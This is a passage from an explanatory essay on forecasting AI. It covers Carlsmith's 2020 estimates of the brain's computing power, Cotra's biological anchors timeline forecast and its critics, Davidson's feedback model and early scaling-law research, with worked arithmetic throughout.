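The figure of 10^15 FLOP/s in the LineShine comparison comes from Carlsmith's 2020 report, which examined the brain's computing power far more thoroughly than Moravec or Kurzweil had. Open Philanthropy wanted to know when AI would be able to do the tasks people do. One of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, had suggested some arguments based on the brain. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried four ways of estimating the brain's operations per second from facts about it.

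Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a machine to do any cognitive task that a human brain can do. One of his examples was taking at most an hour to read a description of a complex software problem and write code that solves it. Another was taking at most a week to review a paper submitted to the journal *Nature*. The machine has to turn the same inputs into equally good outputs, but it doesn't have to work like a brain or be conscious.

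### Counting signals between neurons

Carlsmith gave most weight to what he called the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's cells in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. A process inside a cell can affect behaviour only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells, so the model can leave out processes that don't change those signals.

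The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith assumed that each receives between 0.1 and 1 spikes (signal pulses) per second on average. He allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike that arrives at a synapse. The lowest and highest values give

10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s and

10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith uses a much lower spike rate than Bostrom's 100 signals per second or Kurzweil's 200, mainly because spikes use so much energy. By one estimate he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second in each neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 per second would use more than the whole body. At one spike per second, Kurzweil's count of 10^14 connections gives 10^14 calculations per second instead of 2 × 10^16.

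The number of FLOP per spike is less certain. A spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, and a program can represent this with a single addition. But the effect also builds up and fades over several milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated that modeling this takes 40 FLOP, and Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 allows for other complications.

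A model also has to calculate when each of the roughly 10^11 neurons fires. A simple model by Izhikevich takes 13 FLOP per neuron for each millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which describes how charged particles flow through the cell's membrane, takes 120 FLOP per neuron for each tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought the Hodgkin-Huxley model was more detailed than necessary and used 10^17 FLOP/s as his upper figure.

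Learning was one of his largest uncertainties, but he guessed that it would also fit within 100 FLOP per spike. He expected other kinds of signal to add little, because they are slower, less precise, rarer or less clearly relevant to what the brain does. For example, a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of neuropeptides, which are molecules that drift between cells and affect whole groups of them.

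The range depends heavily on the assumption that modeling an idle synapse takes no computation. Some brain simulations update every synapse at every time step, whether or not a spike has arrived. With steps of one millisecond, even one FLOP per update requires 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. This choice alone raises the estimate by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

Carlsmith also tried the method on a chip that people understand, Nvidia's V100, which has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times per second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick, which gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The real peak is about 10^14, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high, because large numbers of transistors work together on each operation. Groups of neurons may work together in a similar way. In one study that Carlsmith cites, about ten variables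 captured most of the activity in local networks of thousands of neurons. If that is typical, modeling every synapse takes far more computation than necessary. The method could also produce an underestimate if neurons do things that the simple models miss.

### Scaling up from vision

The functional method estimates the whole brain's computing power by scaling up from a part whose work a program can already do, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith thought Moravec's figure was incomplete because the retina also anticipates where a moving object is going, adapts to different light levels and signals when an expected flash doesn't come.

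Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the signals that the retina sends to the brain. Carlsmith scaled two of these networks up to a whole retina and got 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. The brain is 1,000 to a million times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use, so the estimate for the whole brain ranges from 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith considered this weak evidence that his mechanistic range was too low, since nobody had shown that the networks needed to be so large.

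He made another estimate from the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do, takes 10^9 FLOP per picture. People can recognize about ten pictures per second, which would take the network 10^10 FLOP/s. For his middle estimate, Carlsmith assumed that classifying pictures takes up 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, and that a network would need 100 times as much computation to do it as well as a person in every respect. If the visual cortex has 10% of the brain's neurons, the whole brain needs

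10^10 × 100 / (0.01 × 0.1) = 10^15 FLOP/s.

Assuming 1% gives 10^16. Other assumptions gave him results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17, similar to the mechanistic range. But this agreement is weak evidence, because he described the 1% and the factor of 100 as "very made-up" and compared guessing the 1% to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

### Limits from energy and communication

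The third method sets an upper limit from physics. According to Landauer's principle, a computer that erases one bit of information must release at least k × T × ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, this is 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

20 / (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

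An ordinary FLOP takes in two numbers and produces one, so it erases at least one number's worth of bits. With eight-bit numbers, 20 watts would allow at most about 9 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith didn't regard this as a strict limit on the computer needed to match a brain. The brain may not use anything like FLOP, and in theory a computer can do complicated work while erasing hardly any bits. But the brain shows no sign of such efficiency. A typical spike in the cortex uses at least ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. Several, but not all, of the experts he asked were confident that matching the brain would take far fewer FLOP/s than the limit.

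The fourth method, which Carlsmith discussed only briefly, compares how fast brains and computers move information. Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, roughly estimated that neurons send 10^11 bytes per second over short distances and 10^9 across the brain. A V100 exchanges data with its own memory about ten times as fast as the short-distance rate, and with other chips about 300 times as fast as the rate across the brain. If evolution balanced communication and computation about as well as Nvidia's engineers do, the brain has no more computing power than a V100, or 10^14 FLOP/s. But the brain looks much more powerful if one compares memory instead, because storing one byte for each synapse would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s.

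AI Impacts measured communication differently, by how quickly a computer can search a network of connections. It combined an estimate of the brain's communication on this measure with the ratio of communication to arithmetic in eight supercomputers, and got 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, at least 100 times the figure from Christiano's comparison.

| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
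|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Spikes at synapses and models of neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional | Moravec's figure for the retina | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional | Neural networks that predict the retina's signals | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Functional | Image classifier compared with the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Physical limit | Energy needed to erase bits | at most about 7 × 10^21 |
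| Communication | Comparison with a V100 | 10^14 or less |
| Communication | Comparison with eight supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

### Enough, required and equivalent

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. He put the probability that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at less than 10%. Both estimates assume the right software, which he warned may be very hard to create.

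*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), a shorter account of the work, uses a bridge to explain what "enough" means. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge and have only one existing bridge to study. If it contains 100,000 bricks, you know 100,000 is enough, but a better design might need far fewer. If the existing bridge is steel, you can still try to work out how many bricks would do the same job, but no single number of bricks is "equivalent" to it.

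The comparison of LineShine with 2,200 brains therefore means that LineShine has 2,200 times a speed that is probably enough to do what one brain does. The minimum speed needed could be much lower, in which case LineShine could do the work of many more than 2,200 brains if anyone had the software.

Carlsmith's figure covers only arithmetic. He assumed that the computer would have enough memory and bandwidth to keep its processors busy, partly because his colleague Ajeya Cotra needed an estimate in FLOP/s for her forecast of training costs. This simplifies the problem, but the figure alone isn't enough to determine whether a particular machine would be adequate. In 2020, ten V100 chips had a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and cost about $100,000, so a small company could have run human-level AI if arithmetic speed had been the only obstacle. But the ten chips could store only about 3 × 10^11 bytes,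 less than 1% of the memory needed for one byte per synapse.

### Experts who expected higher or lower figures

The experts disagreed partly over how much biological detail to assume at the start. Some began with simple models of neurons and wanted strong evidence before adding anything. Anthony Zador, for example, thought it was enough to model a neuron as adding up its inputs and firing when the total passes a threshold, or something close to that. Others started with the cell's full complexity and would leave out a detail only if there was strong evidence for doing so. Stephen Larson, who works on simulating the roundworm *C. elegans*, recommended planning for the most demanding case while so much remained unknown.

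Experiments couldn't settle the matter because neuroscientists had no way to record all the inputs to a neuron in a living animal. They also didn't know what task most circuits perform, so they couldn't test whether a simplified model performs it. Carlsmith acknowledged, too, that the experts he interviewed may have favored lower figures than the field as a whole.

The best evidence for a high figure came from research on dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its signals. In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues trained neural networks to predict when a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron would fire. They needed a network with seven layers, which by Carlsmith's calculation takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. For a brain with 10^11 neurons, that comes to 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. When the team removed the effects of one type of receptor from the simulated neuron, a network with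 a single hidden layer was enough, which showed that the receptor was a source of the complexity. Dettmers (2015) had already reached about 10^21 FLOP/s by estimating the computations that dendrites and other parts of the neuron might perform.

Carlsmith was cautious about the seven-layer network. Its designers thought a smaller one might work, and they had trained it to predict individual spikes very precisely, though the brain may not need that precision. Predicting a system can also take more computing power than the system itself could provide, as when a supercomputer predicts a hurricane.

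The energy limit also casts doubt on the figure of 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is more than twice the number of eight-bit operations per second that 20 watts could power, even with perfect efficiency. If the brain's operations are anything like FLOP, the brain can't be performing that many, and the network must be doing a lot of unnecessary work.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes argued for a lower figure. He estimated the computing power needed to run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, once people had spent a few years making its algorithm more efficient. He thought 10^13 to 10^14 spikes reach the brain's synapses each second, and he called 10^14 FLOP/s "a very conservative upper bound" for the AI. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, peaks at 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Byrnes was 75% confident that one high-end gaming computer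 of January 2023 would be enough to run the AI.

A commenter replied to Byrnes that the card reaches such speeds only when it multiplies large tables of numbers with few zeros. Brain activity is sparse. If each synapse receives one spike per second, about 99.9% of synapses are idle in any given millisecond, and a graphics card would spend most of its time multiplying by zero or looking for the active synapses. This is a serious problem for a program that copies the brain synapse by synapse, but it matters less for Byrnes's question, because engineers with years to improve the algorithm could design it to suit the chip.

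Users of the forecasting site Metaculus have also predicted how many FLOPS human-level AI would need, in response to a question Anthony Aguirre posted in March 2019. When Byrnes wrote, the crowd's forecast was orders of magnitude above his own. The forecasters had to rely on the same uncertain neuroscience as everyone else, so their forecast is hardly an independent check.

### Comparison with a running language model

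Language models now provide an example of how much computation some human tasks need. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. It has about a trillion of them but uses only 32 billion for each token. At 2 FLOP per active parameter, producing 50 tokens per second takes

2 × (32 × 10^9) × 50 = 3.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

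This is about a third of the lowest figure in Carlsmith's mechanistic range and 1/300 of 10^15. A model would need 10 trillion active parameters to use 10^15 FLOP/s at the same pace.

One of Carlsmith's examples is solving a software problem within an hour. In that time, Kimi K2 can write 180,000 tokens, which takes about 10^16 FLOP. A computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s would do that much arithmetic in about 12 seconds, so 10^15 FLOP/s is far more than necessary for the programming problems that the model can solve. This is consistent with Carlsmith's view, since he claimed only that 10^15 FLOP/s was probably enough and thought that better methods might need less. But it is evidence against treating his range as a minimum for every kind of intelligent work.

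The comparison can't give a figure for everything a brain does. Kimi K2 works with text and doesn't control a body. Its parameters also stay fixed while it runs, whereas a brain keeps learning. An AI that could handle text, control a body and keep learning as well as a person does might need much more computation.

The pace of 50 tokens per second is also a choice. People speak at three or four tokens per second, and at that pace the model would need about 2 × 10^11 FLOP/s. But models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so to reply as quickly as a person, they have to produce tokens much faster than people speak.

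Carlsmith set aside memory and bandwidth, which matter a great deal here. A single V100 has enough peak arithmetic speed to run about 30 copies of Kimi K2 at once, but it lacks the memory and bandwidth to run even one. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up about 10^12 bytes, more than 30 V100s can store. Producing 50 tokens per second for one user would also require reading about 1.6 × 10^12 bytes per second, more than one V100's memory can supply.

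Training Kimi K2 took far more computation than running it does, as was also true of ResNet-152. Moonshot trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A computer just fast enough to run the model at 50 tokens per second would need almost 30,000 years to do that much computation.

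## Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors forecast

Ajeya Cotra, who worked with Carlsmith at Open Philanthropy, asked when somebody could afford to train a mind, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil had asked when a computer would be fast enough to run one. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) tried to predict when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive. TAI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She considered only one route to it, in which a developer trains a single very large model and then runs many copies.

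Cotra's median date was 2052. Her forecast influenced many people who work on AI safety, and she distinguished between running and training a model much more carefully than Moravec and Kurzweil did. But AI has advanced faster than she assumed, mainly because researchers improved their methods more quickly.

### From running a model to training it

Cotra assumed that a transformative model would use 10^16 FLOP for each second of human-like activity. She set this at ten times Carlsmith's figure for the brain because she expected the designs of 2020 to be less efficient than evolution's. Scott Alexander's explanation of the report, *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), pointed out that a Japanese supercomputer could already perform 10^17 FLOP/s. That was fast enough to run ten such models, although none had been developed.

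To estimate how much computation training would take, Cotra first needed the number of parameters. In a typical network, each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 FLOP every time the network runs. She expected the model to run between 0.1 and 10 times per second, since people speak about 2.5 words per second and take about a quarter of a second to react. This gives 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. She chose a middle value of 3 × 10^14, slightly less than the number of synapses in the brain.

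A larger network needs more training examples. Judging by earlier models, Cotra estimated that the number of examples grows with the number of parameters to the power of 0.8. She also had to decide how long each example lasts. She called this the horizon length, which is how much experience a model needs before it can tell whether it did well. With a slot machine, Alexander explained, you find out in a second, but if you start a company, it may take ten years. The total is

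training compute = F × H × K × P^0.8,

where F is the FLOP per second needed to run the model, H is the horizon length in seconds, P is the number of parameters, and K is a constant that she fitted to earlier models. The seconds are "subjective". In one subjective second, a model processes as much as a person does in a second, however long that takes on the clock.

Cotra used a smaller problem as an example. Suppose researchers want a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as people do. She assumed a horizon of one hour, a model somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per second, and a K of 1,700. Training would take

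10^11 × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP,

which would have cost about $200 million in 2020. She thought this explained why nobody had trained such a model.

### The six anchors

Nobody knew how large a transformative model would have to be or how far it would have to look ahead, so Cotra made six estimates from biology, which she called anchors. Each gives a wide range for the compute needed to train such a model with 2020 methods. She weighted the anchors by how likely she thought each was to be right, and reserved 10% of the weight for the possibility that even the highest was too low.

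| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight | Years for better methods to halve it | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 3.5 | 100-fold |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 3 | 100-fold |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 3 | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2 | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 2 | 10,000-fold |
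| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2 | 100,000-fold |

Summaries of the report often give numbers that differ from the report's own. Epoch AI's summary gives the short horizon a 15% weight and the long one 20%, the reverse of Cotra's weights. Astral Codex Ten puts the long horizon at 10^36 FLOP, a hundredth of Cotra's figure.

The three neural network anchors use the formula above with the full-sized model, which needs roughly 10^30 FLOP for every second of horizon. Cotra's short horizons run from one second to 17 minutes, her medium ones to about 12 days, and her long ones to 32 years. The middle of the medium range is about nine hours, or 32,000 seconds, which gives

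32,000 × 10^30 ≈ 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

Cotra considered horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. The case for a long horizon starts with how slowly networks learned. OpenAI's GPT-3 was trained on as much text as a person could read in 3,000 years, but it was much less useful than a person in almost any job. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution gave people this ability by selecting over whole generations, so a developer might need training examples that last months or years.

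But developers might also find shortcuts. They can reward a model for steps that usually lead to good results, without waiting for the results. A long decision often consists of short pieces of reasoning, which a model can learn one at a time. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota trained with a horizon of only two minutes but beat human players in games of about 20 minutes, because its excellent fast combat made up for mediocre strategy. Some researchers also told Cotra that learning to predict what comes next might take most of the computation used in training, and that other skills might then need little more. She gave the medium horizon the most weight as a compromise.

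For the lifetime anchor, she multiplied the brain's 10^15 FLOP/s by the 10^9 seconds it takes a person to reach the age of 32, which gives only 10^24 FLOP. She multiplied this by 1,000 because AI systems needed far more experience than people. AlphaStar, which Google DeepMind trained to play StarCraft, had practised for the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes. She then lowered the probability that an amount of compute companies could already afford would be enough, reasoning that one of them would have built transformative AI if it were so cheap. This brought the median to 10^28 FLOP. She was right not to use 10^24 FLOP, since Moonshot later trained Kimi K2 with three times that much compute and the result wasn't transformative.

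The genome anchor sets the number of parameters at 750 million, one for each byte of the human genome, and the horizon at 1 to 32 years. The idea is that evolution searched among short genomes that build large brains, and engineers might do something similar. Cotra doubted it because a mouse's genome is about as long as a person's. By this reasoning, the video game model should have cost less than $3 million to train, but researchers who had tried to build models of that kind hadn't succeeded. Alexander added that one Japanese plant has a genome fifty times as long as ours.

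For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimated how much computing all animals' nervous systems have done since the first neurons. She assumed 10^21 animals alive at a time, each about as complex as a tiny worm and performing 10^4 FLOP/s, over 10^16 seconds:

10^21 × 10^4 × 10^16 = 10^41 FLOP.

Cotra put the probability that developers would need less computation than animals performed over the course of evolution at about 80%, partly because evolution was so wasteful. By her estimate, AlphaStar's entire training took less computation than the world's animals performed in one second.

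### Prices, spending and algorithms

Cotra then estimated when someone could afford that much computing. In 2020, a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen about a millionfold. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, up from about $1 million for AlphaStar. After that, she assumed spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's economy, a limit she based on projects such as the Manhattan Project.

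Cotra's spending forecast was bold at the time, but it came much closer to the actual cost than superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) did. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's assumptions with predictions from a 2022 forecasting tournament, where the superforecasters expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost about $35 million.

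Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on Hernandez and Brown (2020), *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They took image-recognition networks published between 2012 and 2019 and trained each until it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest. The best network from 2019 needed 44 times less training compute than AlexNet. The compute required therefore halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement per year.

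Cotra assumed slower progress, with halving times of two to three and a half years. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on a simple image test but couldn't test improvements on a transformative model that didn't exist yet. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She acknowledged spending less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the forecast. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, an early critique, noted that she had put most of her effort into the anchors and relatively little into prices, spending and algorithms.

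A hand calculation gives an approximate date for the medium-horizon anchor. By 2045, hardware prices would have halved ten times since 2020, so a dollar would buy about 10^20 FLOP. The spending limit would be roughly $400 billion, enough for 4 × 10^31 FLOP. Between 2025 and 2045, better methods would have halved the anchor's training requirement ten times, from 3 × 10^34 to about 3 × 10^31 FLOP. The training run would therefore become affordable around 2045. In Cotra's full calculation, which covers the whole range of every anchor, progress slows as it approaches each limit.

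The combined forecast gave a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median of 2052 to 2050 and considered medians from 2040 to 2080 plausible. She also thought the probabilities were probably too high for the next few years, when obstacles other than compute could cause delays, and too low for later decades, when researchers would have had time to find methods that needed less compute.

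### Davidson's feedback loop

In Cotra's forecast, progress doesn't speed up when AI becomes able to do research. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added this possibility in 2023. In his model, AI gradually takes over the tasks people do, including those in AI research and chip design. Research then speeds up, and companies invest more as they see the profits.

The length of this transition depends on how much more effective compute it takes to automate all tasks than the easiest 20% of them, measured by economic value. Davidson's central guess was a factor of 10,000. The original settings of his model had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold per year, and at that rate the transition would take ten years. With the extra research and investment, he expected about three years, and significantly superhuman AI within another year, according to Astral Codex Ten.

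The strength of the feedback depends on how much research improves software. Davidson assumed that doubling the research effort leads to 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. Once AI does all the research, doubling its efficiency is like doubling the number of researchers, who then more than double the efficiency again. Progress keeps accelerating until it approaches a limit or something else, such as the supply of chips for experiments, holds it back. If the figure were below 1, each round would produce a smaller gain than the last and progress would slow.

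Davidson's changes moved the median about ten years earlier, to 2043, and the standard settings of his interactive model gave about 2040.

### What the forecasts got wrong

In 2025, John Crox checked Davidson's assumptions against Epoch AI's measurements. Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* in February 2026 that most of the results also apply to Cotra's forecast. Cotra and Davidson had been fairly accurate about spending and the price of computing, but they had not accounted for companies also training models for longer. Their biggest mistake was expecting algorithms to improve 1.3-fold per year, when they actually improved about threefold. By Alexander's figures, effective compute grew 10.7-fold per year instead of the predicted 3.6-fold.

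The difference adds up quickly. Suppose transformative AI needs ten orders of magnitude (10^10 times) more effective compute than the best existing model has. The time needed is

10 / log10(3.6) ≈ 18 years at the expected rate, or

10 / log10(10.7) ≈ 9.7 years at the measured rate.

Correcting only the figure for algorithms would raise the expected rate from 3.6 to 8.3 and shorten the wait to about 11 years. That correction accounts for seven of the eight years between the two results.

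The figure of 3.6 may even be too generous to Cotra. From 2025, her assumptions imply yearly growth of 1.41-fold in spending, 1.32-fold in FLOP per dollar and about 1.3-fold in algorithms, or 2.4-fold combined. At that rate, growth of ten orders of magnitude would take 26 years.

Progress in image recognition turned out to be a poor guide to progress in language models. Alexander explains that researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for the image test, while there was still a lot of room for improvement at the frontier of AI. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, later found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 90% confidence interval of 2 to 22 months. Cotra couldn't have known this in 2020, but Hernandez and Brown's rate would already have been too low, and her decision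 to reduce it made the error worse.

Alexander also says the measured growth lets developers train an AI "10.7x better" each year. This is a mistake, because effective compute measures what goes into a model, not how capable it is. In Davidson's model, going from automating 20% of tasks to automating 100% takes four orders of magnitude of effective compute. If the gains were spread evenly, each order of magnitude would add 20 percentage points. A year of 10.7-fold growth might then take AI from 20% of tasks to about 40%, or twice as many.

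Crox updated the inputs to Davidson's model and found that it predicts full automation of the economy in about 2030. Epoch AI's growth rates moved the date only from 2040 to late 2034, although Alexander attributes the 2030 date to them. Crox also lowered the training compute required for full automation, measured with 2022 methods, from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. He based this on a guess that AI systems in late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. That guess is much harder to check than the growth rates, so the 2030 date is less certain than the finding that Cotra and Davidson underestimated algorithmic progress.

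### What has happened to the anchors

Epoch AI once projected that the largest training run of 2025 would use about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the median of every anchor. But Cotra's medians assume the methods of 2020. If methods improved threefold per year, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2026 has the effective compute of

10^26 × 3^6 ≈ 7 × 10^28 FLOP

in 2020 terms. That is more than the lifetime anchor's median and less than 1% of the short-horizon one. Models trained with about this much compute can do research-level mathematics and write most kinds of software, though they haven't yet changed the economy as much as Cotra had in mind. If AI does so after another hundredfold increase, the short-horizon anchor will have been about right. This is only a rough guide, because it applies one average rate of improvement to models of very different sizes.

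Alexander, by contrast, argued that measurements by the AI evaluator METR had ruled out a short horizon of seconds. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Models could already do most tasks that take people seconds, and some that take hours, without being as capable as people overall.

METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon length describes how long a training example has to be. Language models get much of their knowledge from predicting the next word, a task with a horizon of about a second. These models can do hours of work, which is evidence that short training examples teach skills useful for much longer tasks. This supports the researchers who had told Cotra that prediction might account for most of the computation needed for training.

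### Yudkowsky and paradigm shifts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He expected AI to come from a new method that would make the comparison with biology irrelevant. Alexander illustrated this kind of objection with a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and predicts that people will too once they can build ships as big as the Moon. Ships did keep growing, but people reached space by other means.

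Yudkowsky also doubted that modestly more computing could make up for missing ideas. He challenged his opponents to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times as much computing power as DeepMind's AlphaGo but only the technology of 2006. AlphaGo beat a top professional in 2016. At Cotra's rates, ten years of better algorithms would cut the computing needed by a factor of about 10 to 30, so the challenge should have been more or less feasible. But in 2006, researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers.

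New methods already count as algorithmic progress, because a computer could in principle play perfect Go by searching every possible game, and any better method does the same thing with less computation. But this doesn't justify assuming a steady rate of improvement. The saving over exhaustive search is astronomically large, and it came from particular ideas whose timing nobody could have predicted.

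Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, gave a better answer. He wrote in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique targeted assumptions the report explicitly doesn't make about how transformative AI will be developed. In Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argued that the method is useful for setting limits on the date. If training a huge model with known methods would work by a certain year, a new method could only bring the date forward. This is a good defence of the calculation as a rough latest date, if known methods do work at that scale, but a weaker defence of 2052 as the most reasonable median, since any new method would make that median too late.

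By early 2026, Alexander thought that no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky expected had occurred. The main surprise was that, from 2024, models became much better by reasoning longer before answering, which he considered too small a change to count. Cotra was therefore right that larger training runs and steadily improving methods would drive progress. But Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would come sooner than she predicted, either because existing methods succeeded early or because people found new ones. So far, existing methods have succeeded early, and he has done better than she did on timing.

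A related worry is that the framework may do little to restrict the answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, recalled that he went through Cotra's spreadsheet at the time, changed each number to what he thought was right, and got a median of about 2030. If the same spreadsheet can give 2030 or 2050, much of the result depends on the judgment of the person who fills it in. Kokotajlo accepts that intuition plays a central part, but says that working through the numbers changed his own. The spreadsheet also made it possible to identify later which of Cotra's judgments had been wrong.

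### Nostalgebraist and Moore's law

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's forecast depended mostly on the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computing kept getting cheaper for long enough, people would eventually be able to afford even the computation required by the evolution anchor, so the details of the anchors would hardly matter.

Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, such as no meteorite hitting the Earth, and that Cotra's calculation is still useful once you accept them. He also expected human-level AI to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, in which case the assumption won't matter much.

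That reply works for early dates but not for Cotra's own median. In her forecast, spending reaches its limit in the early 2040s and then grows only as fast as the economy. Algorithmic progress for the medium-horizon anchor reaches its limit at about the same time. After that, nearly all further progress comes from cheaper hardware, so Nostalgebraist was right about the period in which her median falls but wrong about what would matter most before then.

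His most valuable criticism turned out to be an aside, in which he warned readers not to put much trust in the forecast for algorithms because Cotra had based it on one paper about image classifiers.

### Hobbhahn and fixed growth rates

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, thought Cotra's forecast was overconfident. She had used a range of values for the compute required, but a single fixed value for the time hardware prices take to halve and for each anchor's rate of algorithmic progress. Hobbhahn wanted these to be ranges too, and to change over time. He also had two more years of data than Cotra, and correctly predicted that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed.

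In Cotra's defence, she published optimistic and pessimistic versions of the forecast and let readers change the numbers themselves. When Alexander tried this in 2022, he made algorithms improve faster, but also slowed the fall in hardware prices, cut the spending limit to a tenth, lowered economic growth and changed the weights of the anchors. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes didn't do much. But several of them partly cancelled each other out. Changing one input at a time would have shown much more clearly how sensitive the forecast was to algorithms.

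Growth rates deserved as much attention as the anchors. A long horizon needs a thousand times as much compute as a medium one, but at 3.6-fold growth per year, that delays the result by only a little over five years. In the example with ten orders of magnitude, using the wrong growth rate shifts the date by eight years. Alexander suggests that if Cotra had used ranges for the growth rates, a formal analysis could have shown that they were crucial and given more weight to early dates. She gave only about a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031.

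In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Cotra moved her own median forecast to 2040. Two years earlier, that had been the earliest median she considered plausible. She said the change came mostly from further thought and talking to people, rather than from events in the world.

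## Scaling laws and the falling computing cost of a given ability

The best case for judging AI by its computing power rests on the history of AI research and on experiments in which more training compute improved language models by a predictable amount, rather than on comparisons with the brain. But the same research also found that the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, and estimates of how fast differ widely.

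### Sutton's bitter lesson

In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), concluded from 70 years of research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Chess researchers had tried to program the understanding of strong players, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov mainly by searching deeply. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, programs based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical programs that did more computation. Methods that relied on computation later prevailed in Go and computer vision too.

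Sutton thought researchers kept making this mistake because they planned as if their computers would never get faster. On a fixed computer, the quickest way to improve a program is to build in human knowledge. When computing gets cheaper, search and learning improve but the built-in knowledge does not. He called the lesson bitter because researchers would rather succeed through their own understanding of a problem.

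Sutton's argument is stronger than Moravec's because it doesn't rely on an estimate of the brain's computing power or include a predicted date. It is also narrower, because Sutton was comparing methods, and researchers first had to invent the successful ones. More computing power helps only if researchers have a method that can use it, and some learning methods use it much better than others.

### What scaling laws predict

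In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI measured how compute affects learning. They trained language models of many sizes on different amounts of text and recorded the pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The loss fell along smooth curves, some of which held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

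Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised these results in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Their formula is

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

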